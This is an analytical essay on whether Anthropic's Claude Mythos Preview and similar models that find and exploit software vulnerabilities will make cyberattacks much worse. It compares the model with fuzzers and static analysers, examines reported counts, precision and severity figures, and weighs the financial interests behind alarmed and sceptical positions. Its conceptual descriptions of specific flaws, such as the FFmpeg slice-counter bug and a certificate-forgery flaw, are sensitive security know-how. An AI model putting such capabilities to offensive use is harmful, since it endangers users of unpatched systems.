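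Even so, $20,000 is cheap. Google paid the same amount for one of the browser flaws found in the SEC-bench Pro tests. It is a lot of money for a volunteer project, but a criminal gang or an intelligence service could easily afford it.

In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, written shortly before the Mythos announcement, Thomas Ptacek (2026) explains why the price matters so much. He spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living. He argues that most software has been protected partly by good engineering and partly by a shortage of experts. Those who could find serious flaws concentrated on browsers and phones, where a working exploit brought the most money and prestige. Some spent months learning how computers draw fonts because flaws in font code helped them break into browsers. Hardly anyone with that skill looked at printers, routers or hospital equipment.

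Ptacek thinks language models end this shortage. Most flaws belong to known types, and models have been trained on descriptions of every type, along with vast amounts of source code. The remaining work is to find out whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw. This takes patience more than insight, and an agent can keep testing its guesses for as long as someone pays to run it. Attackers could then "just aim at everything" instead of choosing their targets carefully.

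Ptacek's view is not wholly independent of Anthropic's, because much of his evidence came from a conversation with Nicholas Carlini about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. But he also tried the argument on veteran researchers for a week, and none disagreed with the direction of his forecast, though some doubted how far it would go. One expected the layers of protection in modern systems to keep flaws hard to exploit even when they are easy to find. Another, whom Ptacek calls the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows, agreed that agents would find working zero-days in nearly everything, but only by varying techniques that people had written down, and many of the best have never been published.

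### Why other companies would follow

According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and the ability came from improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Outsiders can't inspect the training, but the explanation is plausible because a model that can follow data through unfamiliar code to repair it can use the same skill to attack it. AI companies compete fiercely to sell coding models, so a company could hardly avoid developing this skill without giving up one of its main products.

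The case for alarm depends most on the premise that attackers will also have such models. If only one company had one and lent it only to defenders, making old flaws easier to find would be almost entirely good. The other premises matter less, because skilled criminals and spies could do great damage even if beginners could not, and many flaws from last year would be as dangerous as a few from the 1990s.

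It is also the premise that later events have supported best. Ptacek predicted that Chinese open-weight models would reach the same abilities within nine months, and in June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. OpenAI was quicker. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" the rate of progress that the UK government's testers had estimated in February.

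Australia's signals intelligence agency went further in a statement quoted in iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. It pointed to researchers who had reproduced many of the Mythos discoveries with cheap open-weight models, and concluded that it was no longer safe to assume hostile actors would lag many months behind. If the agency is right, the ability is spreading as those who are alarmed predict, but withholding Mythos Preview can only have delayed hostile actors for part of the time Anthropic hoped.

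There is less evidence about beginners. Anthropic reports that some of its engineers without security training got working exploits overnight, but they were still engineers at an AI company. The Record quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as warning specifically of AI tools in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals".

### Governments and maintainers

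On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called together the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) relied on anonymous sources, but White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television. In remarks printed in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), he added that the bankers were already in town that day.

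A week later two British ministers, Kendall and Jarvis, wrote to the country's business leaders. In *AI cyber threats* (2026), they argued that the most serious attacks had always depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI models were now learning to do such work. They cited OpenAI's plans as evidence that the change went beyond Anthropic, and told ordinary companies to expect attacks because "attackers go where defences are weakest". On the same day, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that the newest models could reportedly cut the time needed to find flaws and build exploits from months to hours. In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) told business leaders that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

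These warnings show how seriously governments took the matter, but they add little evidence of their own. Most officials were relying on secondhand reports, as the word "reportedly" in the Singapore advisory suggests. The main exception is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tested the model itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving quickly, and the testers expect more like it. Their simulated networks had no active defenders, so they could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected network.

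Willison gave more weight to the people who receive vulnerability reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, used to find AI-written reports obviously wrong and rather funny. Then, he said, "something happened a month ago, and the world switched", and open-source projects began getting good reports of real flaws. Daniel Stenberg of curl described a similar change and was spending hours a day on the reports. Neither sells language models. Both spoke before the announcement, so most of the reports they describe presumably came from models that anyone could already use.

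### Why the alarmed expect defenders to win eventually

Many of those who raise the alarm think defenders will end up with the advantage. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, which people once feared would mainly help attackers. Attackers did use fuzzers, but they also became a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of language models once developers can check new code before release and remove flaws before attackers see them. In June Anthropic wrote of a possible "permanent advantage for defenders". The Five Eyes agencies also expect AI to improve defence over time, and TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'* quotes Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that such tools can strengthen defences if they are properly secured.

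The alarm is mainly about the years when models can already find old flaws but the fixes have not reached everyone. Attackers need only one flaw, which matters most for systems that nobody updates. Ptacek worries about equipment in regional banks and hospitals, where installing a fix can require someone to drive to the building and press a button on the machine. He worries little about Chrome or the iPhone, whose makers have large security teams and send out fixes automatically. Better checking of new code does not help the bank and hospital equipment, which may stay in use for many years with every flaw it had when it was installed.

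## The case that this is routine

The security entrepreneur Jeremiah Grossman published his essay *The AI Vulnerability Surge That Doesn’t Change a Thing* (2026) on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though he does not mention Mythos. He calls recent demonstrations of AI finding and exploiting flaws "genuinely impressive" but argues that they won't lead to a wave of new break-ins.

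The case for calm combines arguments from several people and is stronger than any one of them. Each new kind of tool finds many old flaws at first, then fewer. Fuzzers also worried people at first, but they became standard defensive tools. Attackers use few of the flaws that are found, because they have easier ways in. Organisations therefore gain more from basic precautions, such as installing fixes promptly, than from worrying about any single flaw. The most dramatic announcements also helped the companies that made them to sell something.

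Some sceptics say that the models can do less than their makers claim. Others say that the results are real but ordinary. People often confuse these views, although different evidence bears on them. Anthropic could answer the charge of exaggeration by publishing every flaw with proof, but that would not answer Grossman's argument, which is about what attackers do with flaws.

### The history of fuzzing

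Fuzzing began as a student project. In 1988 Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was connected to a computer by telephone during a storm and noticed that noise on the line was crashing programs. His students then fed random characters to the standard programs of the Unix operating system. By 1990 they had crashed between a quarter and a third of the programs on every version of Unix they tried.

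It was reasonable to fear fuzzers, because anyone could run one without understanding the target program, and an attacker who found a crash had no reason to report it. Attackers did start using them, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge.

Defenders caught up partly because of Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers discovered in the encryption library OpenSSL in 2014. It let anyone on the internet read fragments of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords. Much of the web relied on OpenSSL, but the project had hardly any paid staff. The mistake was simple, and a fuzzer could have caught it. Google responded by launching OSS-Fuzz at its own expense in December 2016.

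Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), an essay by the founder of a company that sells a static analyser, describes this spending as a way of making fuzzing less useful to attackers. He points out that people could have said many of the same things about fuzzing as they now say about Mythos, yet the launch of OSS-Fuzz did not make the chairman of the Federal Reserve summon the banks. (He adds that maybe it should have.)

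He also writes that fuzzing "fell off way faster than I expected", and he expects language models to follow the same course. Returns fall because any tool finds the easy flaws first. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and each run has a 10% chance of finding each of the 10 easy ones and a 0.1% chance of finding each of the other 90. Fifty independent runs would find about 14 flaws on average, including nearly all the easy ones. The next fifty would find about 4 more. Someone who saw only the first fifty runs would badly overestimate how many more flaws the tool would find.

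The fuzzing record also makes the reported vulnerability counts less surprising. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who writes the blog flyingpenguin, argues in *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that finding thousands of vulnerabilities is not new, because OSS-Fuzz had found more than 10,000 years earlier. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects by 2 November and knew that 629 of them had been fixed. However, OSS-Fuzz took more than eight years to reach 13,000 and started on code that hardly anyone had fuzzed, while Anthropic's models were looking for vulnerabilities that fuzzers had missed.

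### Where the comparison with fuzzers fails

A fuzzer only produces an input that crashes the program. Somebody still has to work out why it crashed, whether an attacker could benefit and how to build an exploit. These steps need rare skills, so the spread of fuzzers did not give everyone the ability to attack software. Language models can do some of this work. They can explain a flaw in plain English, and the strongest can write a working exploit.

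Semgrep's founder considers exploit-building the biggest advance in Mythos because it makes the model more accurate as well as more dangerous. Models still report flaws that don't exist, but one that can build exploits can check a suspected flaw by testing whether an exploit for it works. A senior researcher at his company once dismissed a model's finding because the exploit did not seem to work. The model responded by showing that the researcher was wrong, whereas a fuzzer cannot respond to objections.

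Models also improve faster than fuzzers did. In the example above, the yield falls because the remaining flaws are too hard for the tool. A better model might raise the chance of finding each of them from 0.1% to 10%, which would lead to a second burst of discoveries. So each model's yield could fall while the total number of flaws found keeps climbing for years.

Even a falling yield would protect users only if defenders and attackers found the same flaws. If different searches find different flaws, defenders could fix thousands and still leave attackers with plenty. Semgrep's founder leaves open whether different searches find the same flaws. In the Berkeley team's open search, GPT-5 missed three of the seven zero-days that the weaker GPT-4.1 found. The sample is small, but it suggests that the overlap can be far from complete even between two models from the same company.

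### Which flaws attackers use

According to Grossman, attackers have exploited only 1–2% of known CVEs. Companies carry long backlogs of unfixed vulnerabilities year after year, and most of these never cause a loss. He reasons that if attackers were short of flaws, they would be using the ones already public. Instead, most break-ins begin with a deceptive email, a reused password, a forgotten system or a flaw that is years old. Criminals run businesses, so they repeat what works. If models find a flood of new flaws, the share that attackers never exploit may rise, perhaps to 99.999%.

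He makes a partial exception for governments, which might use AI to exploit a wider range of flaws, but he thinks they target relatively few organisations.

This is the best argument for calm, because it holds even if every claim about the models is true. The 1–2% figure is less solid. Grossman attributes it to reports from and conversations with companies that investigate break-ins, but he names no dataset, and investigators can count only the attacks that somebody noticed. Attacks could also increase even if the percentage stays low. Attackers who use 1% of 10,000 flaws use 100, but if models raise the number of flaws to 50,000 and the share halves, they use 250.

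The deeper disagreement is about why attackers ignore most flaws. Grossman thinks attackers have never lacked flaws or exploits and choose the few that are profitable. Ptacek thinks experts were too scarce to bother with most software. If Ptacek is right, the old percentage of flaws exploited reflects the old price of an exploit, and the percentage will change when the price does. Both explanations fit the past data, so only data from later attacks can settle the question.

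The security firm TrustedSec takes a position close to Grossman's. It accepts that Mythos is good at finding bugs and helping to write exploits, but says most organisations have a bigger and "much more boring" problem with ransomware gangs, stolen passwords, known flaws and networks that intruders can move through too easily. Ottenheimer tells security chiefs to refuse requests for a special budget against "AI hackers" and to spend the money on faster patching, better intruder detection and an accurate list of their equipment.

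Many of those who are alarmed recommend the usual precautions. When the Five Eyes agencies issued their warning in June, Bruce Schneier remarked that their advice was what everyone always gives, "albeit with newfound urgency". Some of these precautions also work against unknown flaws. For example, dividing a network into sealed sections limits intruders however they got in. But prompt patching, which is near the top of most such lists, does nothing against a zero-day.

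### The charge of exaggeration

Ottenheimer disputes the results in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. He found that the system card, Anthropic's 244-page account of how it tested the model, had seven pages on cyber security. Those pages gave no false-alarm rate and did not compare the model with any fuzzer or static analyser.

His strongest example is an experiment on the Firefox browser. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes and asked it to turn them into exploits. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found the crashes, and Firefox's makers had already fixed them. The test used the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, without the browser's outer layers of protection. The model succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72%, and newspapers repeated the figure. But nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two from the test, the success rate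 fell to 4.4%, a result it also published, but deep in the system card.

So the 181 exploits were not separate achievements, and their number does not measure breadth, but they are still evidence of progress. Schneier and Lie report that Anthropic's previous flagship model produced only two exploits. Ottenheimer quotes the system card as saying that a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, identified the same two flaws as promising but could not exploit them. He dismisses exploiting them as mechanical work for which human specialists have had tools for years, while Semgrep's founder considers it the main achievement.

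In a reply to a reader under the same post, Ottenheimer grants that Mythos has improvements, but he objects that an "incremental improvement on undefended targets" is far from a model too dangerous to release. He compares the episode to the Michelangelo virus of 1992. The antivirus seller John McAfee predicted five million infections and sales tripled, but by Ottenheimer's account only a few thousand computers caught it.

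In June, Ottenheimer (2026), in *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing*, compared 75 fixes with the 23,019 flaws that Mythos had reported by then. The gap is weaker evidence against Mythos than it looks, because Anthropic sends flaws to maintainers only after human review, and people had checked just 1,752 of them. The November figures are 629 fixes for 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. That is still low, but slow repair does not show that the flaws aren't real.

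Sceptics often quote Schneier, though he only partly agrees with them. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, a post from April, he called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. In the same post he wrote that the people who were panicking were right about the problem, even if nobody could predict the timing. In his May essay, *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, he suggests that Anthropic limited the release out of necessity and presented this as a virtue, because Mythos was expensive to run and the company seemed to lack the resources for a general release. He then writes that "the truth is scary", because many companies' models are getting good at finding vulnerabilities.

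*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026) flatly denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, but gives no measurements. Anthropic's private crash-finding test, in which Mythos Preview beat Claude Opus 4.8, is evidence against this. Daniel Stenberg also called the publicity a marketing stunt after a Mythos scan of curl.

| Author | Are the claims about Mythos exaggerated? | Will such models make attacks much worse? |
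|---|---|---|
| Grossman | Does not discuss Mythos | No |
| TrustedSec | Accepts that it finds flaws well | Other problems matter more for most organisations now |
| Ottenheimer | Yes | No |
| Schneier | Yes | Yes, at least in the short term |
| Semgrep's founder | The publicity is, the results broadly are not | Yes, unless defenders spend more |

### What each side sells

Anthropic had much to gain from attention. It listed Mythos Preview at five times the price of its flagship model, and on 1 June, after a funding round that valued it at nearly a trillion dollars, it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Ottenheimer notes that several companies trying the model, including Google, Nvidia and Cisco, are also investors in Anthropic. JPMorganChase, a Glasswing launch partner, includes JPMorgan, which is reportedly among the banks in talks to manage the share sale. Anthropic (2026)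 also lists CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as partners, and both sell protection against cyberattacks.

The critics' favourite evidence comes from AISLE, a competing start-up that reproduced some of Anthropic's showcase findings with cheaper models. AISLE sells a system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities. In its launch statement, AISLE (2025) names a chief scientist who used to do research at Anthropic, and investors who hold senior posts at Google and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, it later pitched a product to organisations that could not get Mythos. AISLE profits if customers believe that a good system matters more than an exclusive model, but not if they conclude that the danger is routine. AISLE also warns in that statement that attackers with AI can exploit new flaws within minutes.

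Semgrep's founder openly acknowledges that he expects companies to need to spend more on securing their code and that his company sells tools for that. Grossman runs Root Evidence (2026), which advises customers on which flaws to fix and promises to cover losses if its recommendations fail them. That business depends on his claim that most flaws never matter. Ottenheimer declares no tie to Anthropic or its partners. He and Schneier wrote an essay together for IEEE Spectrum in 2025, so their views are not entirely independent, though Ottenheimer also attacked an emergency briefing on Mythos that Schneier had contributed to.

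Some readers have asked whether Schneier has an interest too, after an unconfirmed second-hand report that his LinkedIn profile listed him as an adviser to AISLE. The company's launch statement does not name him, and his list of publications shows no such role, but neither would necessarily mention one. An advisory role would matter because Schneier has repeatedly cited AISLE's results as evidence that Mythos is not special, and his posts about them mention no connection.

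A financial interest gives people a reason to choose flattering examples and leave out failures, which is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Anthropic profits if Mythos looks exceptional and AISLE profits if it doesn't, so profit alone can't settle which company is right. A financial interest matters more when others can't check the claim. Willison could check Anthropic's claim about the 27-year-old flaw by finding the fix in OpenBSD's public records. In April, nobody outside Anthropic could check its claim of "thousands" of vulnerabilities, and nobody can check Grossman's conversations with investigators.

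## Whether the reported flaws are real and serious

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them contain a vulnerability. A checker flags all ten, but it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,990, which adds 999 false alarms. Only 10 of its 1,009 reports are real, a precision of about 1%. If each report takes an hour to check, the maintainers spend about a hundred hours for every real vulnerability. To reach 90% precision while still catching all ten, the checker could wrongly flag only about one in every 9,000 functions that have no vulnerability.

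A tool that reports ten real flaws among about 1,000 false alarms is useful only if someone can discard the false alarms with little effort. A second check that kept nine of the real flaws and rejected 99% of the false alarms would leave a manageable list of about 19 reports, nine of them real. Anthropic uses another copy of the model as one such check, though the two copies probably share some of their mistakes. A check that runs the program is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

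### Verification by crash

A sanitizer can confirm memory flaws. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 Firefox bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic reported were real, and that they had seen no false alarms in FFmpeg either. If 3% of such Firefox reports were false, 112 real ones in a row would happen only about one time in thirty. These results reflect the model and the sanitizer together, and they don't measure severity.

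A crash gives Carlini and colleagues a near-perfect check that a flaw is real, but they acknowledge that logic flaws rarely cause one. Sometimes a working exploit can serve as the check instead. In wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, Mythos Preview found a flaw that let an attacker forge certificates and make a fake bank website look genuine. The model built an exploit for it, and anyone can test whether the library accepts a forged certificate.

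In other cases, a person has to judge from the code whether a flaw is real. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the published record of a different flaw in the same library, states that the model found it by reading the code and that it was "not yet dynamically reproduced". The record includes no input that triggers the flaw, but an outside security firm and the library's maintainers accepted it as real.

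Memory flaws are easy to check, and this affects which results reach the public. It was one reason Carlini and colleagues concentrated on them in April and, according to VentureBeat, the reason for the same choice in Anthropic's earlier work. Perfect scores like the one for Firefox therefore provide little evidence about other kinds of flaw.

The balance has shifted somewhat since then. By November, Anthropic's public dashboard of its findings in open-source software listed 95 published CVE entries. About seven in ten were memory flaws, but four of the ten rated critical were not, including one that let someone become the administrator of a chat server without logging in.

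### The May figures

In April, flyingpenguin also complained that Anthropic's system card had no list of CVEs or breakdown by severity. Anthropic has since published much of this. On 22 May 2026, it reported that Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical, and people had checked 1,752 of those.

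Six outside firms did nearly all the checking, and Anthropic did the rest. The reviewer reproduces each flaw and reassesses its severity. If the flaw is real, someone checks for an existing fix before writing to the maintainers. Reviewers found that 1,587 of the 1,752 reported flaws (90.6%) were real, and that 1,094 (62.4% of the total) were real and of high or critical severity. The other 493 real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated.

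A precision of 90.6% is very good by the standard of the opening example. Anthropic chose and pays the firms, which is a reason for some caution, but the firms also have reputations to protect. Some software makers reached similar conclusions about their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of Firefox while testing the model. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner that runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers, but it gives no figure for either rate.

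Anthropic then applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates that the model had rated high or critical, and projected that nearly 3,900 would prove to be high or critical. The projection is sound only if the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones.

### How Anthropic chose what to check

Anthropic sent the most severe findings to human reviewers, so the checked candidates were not a random sample. SecurityWeek reported in May that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates at all levels of severity, of which 1,726 were real. Of the 1,900, 1,752 had a high or critical rating, so reviewers had checked only about 150 of the nearly 17,000 candidates that the model rated lower. The 90.6% figure is therefore almost no evidence of how many lower-rated candidates are real.

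The May figures also include no reason why reviewers saw these 1,752 severe candidates before the other 4,450. The unchecked candidates could hold up less often if Anthropic started with the clearest reports, or more often if it started with the most alarming claims, which have more room for exaggeration. If they held up only half as often as the checked ones, the total would be about 2,500 high or critical flaws instead of 3,900. If none of them held up, there would still be 1,094, found by one model in a few months.

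Later reviews give some evidence that Anthropic did not pick out the best reports first. By 2 November reviewers had checked 6,376 candidates and found that 6,009 (94.2%) were real. Among the roughly 4,500 checked after May, the rate was about 96%. If the best reports had come first, the rate should have fallen. But newer models, which may be more accurate, contributed to the later batch, so the two batches are not strictly comparable.

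"Real" also has a broad meaning in these figures. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates of known flaws as true positives, along with flaws the maintainers do not intend to fix. A maintainer may leave a flaw unfixed because no attacker can reach the code, or because the project never promised to protect against that kind of attack. Curl's maintainers would call many such cases ordinary bugs. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although patches take time.

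### How serious the flaws are

In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports and came within one level in 98%. In May, reviewers confirmed the rating for only 62.4% of the candidates rated high or critical, which seems hard to reconcile with the April figures.

Part of the gap comes from false reports, which lower the May figure but don't affect the April one because they have no severity to rate. Without them, the May figure rises to 69%. The April figure also includes agreement on medium and low flaws. If the model had rated only 70 of the 198 flaws high or critical, reviewers could have moved 22 of those down to medium, confirmed the other 48 (69%), and still agreed with 89% of the ratings overall. However, Anthropic sent its most severe findings for review, so the April batch probably contained few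 milder ones.

The November dashboard points to a better explanation. It compares the ratings for 1,868 flaws.

| Model's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The firms' severity ratings match the model's exactly for 88% of the flaws, almost the same as in April. Of the 1,430 flaws that the model rated high or critical, the firms placed 1,373 (96%) in those two levels, compared with 69% in May. But the table includes fewer than a third of the 6,009 flaws that reviewers had confirmed. It covers only flaws that Anthropic has reported to maintainers or plans to report, and Anthropic reports the severe ones first. A flaw that a firm has downgraded is therefore less likely to appear.

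Selecting which reports to list can greatly raise the agreement rate. Suppose the model rates 100 candidates high or critical, and reviewers confirm 62, downgrade 28 and reject 10. If Anthropic lists the 62 and 5 of the downgraded ones, agreement on the list is 93%, although the model was right only 62% of the time. April's 198 reports may have gone through a similar selection. The May figure is a better guide to whether a new high rating from the model is correct, because it includes the failures.

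The 88% also depends heavily on the large number of high ratings. A reviewer who rated every flaw in the table high without reading it would match the firms 65% of the time. The model did worse at the top level, where the firms agreed with only 170 of its 302 critical ratings, or 56%, though they rated most of the others high. Across all levels, the firms lowered the model's rating about three times as often as they raised it. Anthropic attributes this to the firms' knowledge of project-specific rules that the model did not have.

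Maintainers, who know their software best, sometimes rate flaws lower still. They rated the wolfSSL encryption flaw medium after the model and the firm had both rated it high. The firm and the maintainers both gave a medium rating to the memory flaw recorded in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-VV0PRKKV · wolfssl/wolfssl*, which the model had rated high. The model and the maintainers agreed on the certificate flaw, which Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* lists as critical. wolfSSL has since credited Mythos Preview with helping to harden its code.

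A severity rating is a prediction of what an attacker could do, and it can be too high or too low. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that looked harmless from the source code, because a standard protection should have blocked any attack. The protection did not apply, but this became clear only when the model tried to build an exploit. A reviewer working from the code alone would have rated the flaw too low.

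### The count since May

Candidates have accumulated much faster than people can check them. On 8 October, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates and approximately 6,000 reviews, and attributed the gap to a shortage of human reviewers. Less than four weeks later, the dashboard showed 37,966 candidates but only 6,376 reviews. About 31,600 candidates, or five in six, were still waiting for review.

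Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reported in September that there were 21,119 candidates that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed. The figures were from May and came from Echo, a company that sells software supply-chain security. The title was still accurate in November.

Anthropic defines a candidate as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that the model produces, before anyone has checked whether it is a real vulnerability. Some candidates later turn out to be the same flaw. In November, Anthropic lowered its total of reports to maintainers by removing many that duplicated its other findings and some that it had withdrawn.

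Many reports reach maintainers without a human check. In April, Anthropic said that its contractors were validating each one. Some maintainers then asked to receive findings straight away, and by May Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked reports. By November it had sent 3,225 unchecked reports out of 5,087, or 63%, and according to the dashboard these may include false alarms. The 94.2% therefore does not apply to most of what maintainers receive. The dashboard also lists 3,635 reports as "acknowledged", which means only that maintainers had replied.

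In October, Anthropic began offering unreviewed reports more widely. Its *OSS Scanner* describes a free service that sends important open-source projects the model's findings as soon as a scan ends. It recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

*Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports another large count from October, which should not be added to the vulnerability totals because it covers a different kind of finding. The issues came from a search of 25 open-source projects for code needlessly exposed to strangers and for settings that undermine one another. In one program, a setting meant to delay an identity check had switched it off for 21 years, so a server meant to accept only trusted clients would accept anyone. A reviewer can confirm such a case by setting up the server and trying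 to connect. Whether code is needlessly exposed is more a matter of opinion, because it depends on what the people running the program need.

### April's sealed documents

Anthropic's April post gave hashes for fifteen documents. The documents included two web browser exploits, a way to bypass a smartphone's lock screen, and several methods for an ordinary user to take full control of a computer. Anthropic's limit for releasing each document was 135 days after it reported the flaw, so the limit for anything reported by 7 April had passed by 20 August.

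On 17 July, before that date, the post still showed fifteen bare hashes, and Anthropic does not appear to have revealed what is behind any of them since. The flaws may still be real, and the dashboard lists several that fit the April descriptions. One, in Firecracker, could let a cloud customer's system write into the memory of the machine it runs on. It fits a flaw that Carlini and colleagues had described in an unnamed cloud program and that the model had failed to turn into a working exploit. Another, in the encryption library Botan, resembles a certificate flaw that they had called critical, though the dashboard rates the Botan flaw as high severity. The dashboard also lists flaws in FreeBSD and Linux that let an ordinary user take control of the machine.

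These matches are likely but unproven. For each flaw, Anthropic computes the dashboard's hash from a different document than the one used for the April hash, so the dashboard's records cannot verify the April hashes. Verifying them requires the original files, and until Anthropic releases those, outsiders cannot check the claimed browser exploits and lock-screen bypass.

The dashboard's system, which held 7,349 entries by November, is more informative than the April hashes. When a flaw's disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes a document that includes the severity ratings from the time of sealing, so Anthropic cannot quietly adjust a rating after a maintainer disagrees. The dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared.

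### What would settle the question

A random sample of the unreviewed candidates would be more informative about the backlog than thousands of further reviews of the most severe findings. If reviewers checked 400 candidates chosen at random, they could probably estimate the share of real flaws in the whole backlog to within five percentage points. That is less than a tenth of the reviewing the firms did between May and November. The reviewers should not see the model's rating before choosing their own, and they should report memory flaws separately, since a sanitizer can confirm only those.

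The maintainers would then have to judge each flaw that held up, including whether it was new to them and whether they considered it a vulnerability. Projects that join the scanning service will already be making these judgements about unreviewed reports. Publishing the judgements would give the first large measure of the model's precision without human help, though projects that volunteer may not be typical. A controlled attempt to exploit the flaws that maintainers rate high or critical would test whether they deserve that rating. A failed attempt would prove less than a successful one, because a better attacker might still succeed.

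## Comparison with fuzzers, static analysers and human testers

### A number with two meanings

The 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg is a good example of what fuzzers miss. FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format, divides each frame into numbered slices. It keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to, because it treats neighbouring blocks differently if they share a slice. Carlini and colleagues explain that the table can hold numbers only up to 65,535, which it also uses to mark empty positions, but the slice counter has no limit. If a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last slice has the same number as the marker. The decoder then treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes outside the memory it should use.

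Random changes to a video file almost never produce a frame with tens of thousands of valid slices, because they usually break the file first. Keeping the files that reach new code doesn't help a fuzzer build up to such a frame, since the thousandth slice runs the same code as the tenth. Automated tests could therefore run the faulty line five million times without a crash.

Someone reading the code can find the flaw without first building a file that triggers it. They have to notice that the table stops at 65,535, that the counter doesn't, and that 65,535 already means "empty". This is hard to spot. Human reviewers had missed it since 2010, when a rewrite turned a harmless oversight from 2003 into a vulnerability. A static analyser could warn that the code copies a large number into a small space, but C programs do this so often that the warning would be easy to ignore.

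Anthropic judged the FFmpeg flaw not critical because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place. Anthropic also sells the model and chose the example, from a program that people had fuzzed for years. Fuzzers had already found most of the flaws they could easily find there, so judging them by the remaining flaws understates what they can do. But *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, mentions a similar case, a memory flaw in the database program SQLite that Google's Big Sleep system found after existing fuzzing had missed it.

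### A false alarm

Static analysers have the opposite problem with a short program from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free test cases for security tools. The program makes a list of three items: the word "safe", some text from the user, and the word "moresafe". It removes the first item and puts the second of the remaining two into a database query. That item is always "moresafe", so the user's text never reaches the query.

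If the text did reach the query, the user could change what the query does, a common flaw called SQL injection. A simple pattern-matcher flags any query built from a variable, so it flags this program. Better analysers trace where the user's text goes, but many don't distinguish between the items in a list, so once unchecked text goes in, they treat everything that comes out as unchecked. This way they don't have to track every position in every list, and they miss fewer real flaws, but they raise false alarms like this one.

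In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports giving the program to more than 25 language models. DeepSeek R1 traced the list correctly in all four trials, and OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so in all three of theirs. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were also right. Qwen3 32B was right in three of four trials and o4-mini in one of three. Three other Claude models were borderline. GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120b, the larger version of GPT-OSS-20b, raised the same false alarm as a pattern-matcher.

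Fort founded AISLE, which competes with Anthropic, and uses the results to argue that small, cheap models can beat large ones. One snippet is weak evidence for that, especially since it is public and was probably in the models' training data. The results do show that a model can avoid this kind of false alarm, though many don't. The warning still has some value, because the program is "safe by accident", as o3's output described it, and a small change to the list could make it vulnerable.

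### Agents against conventional analysers

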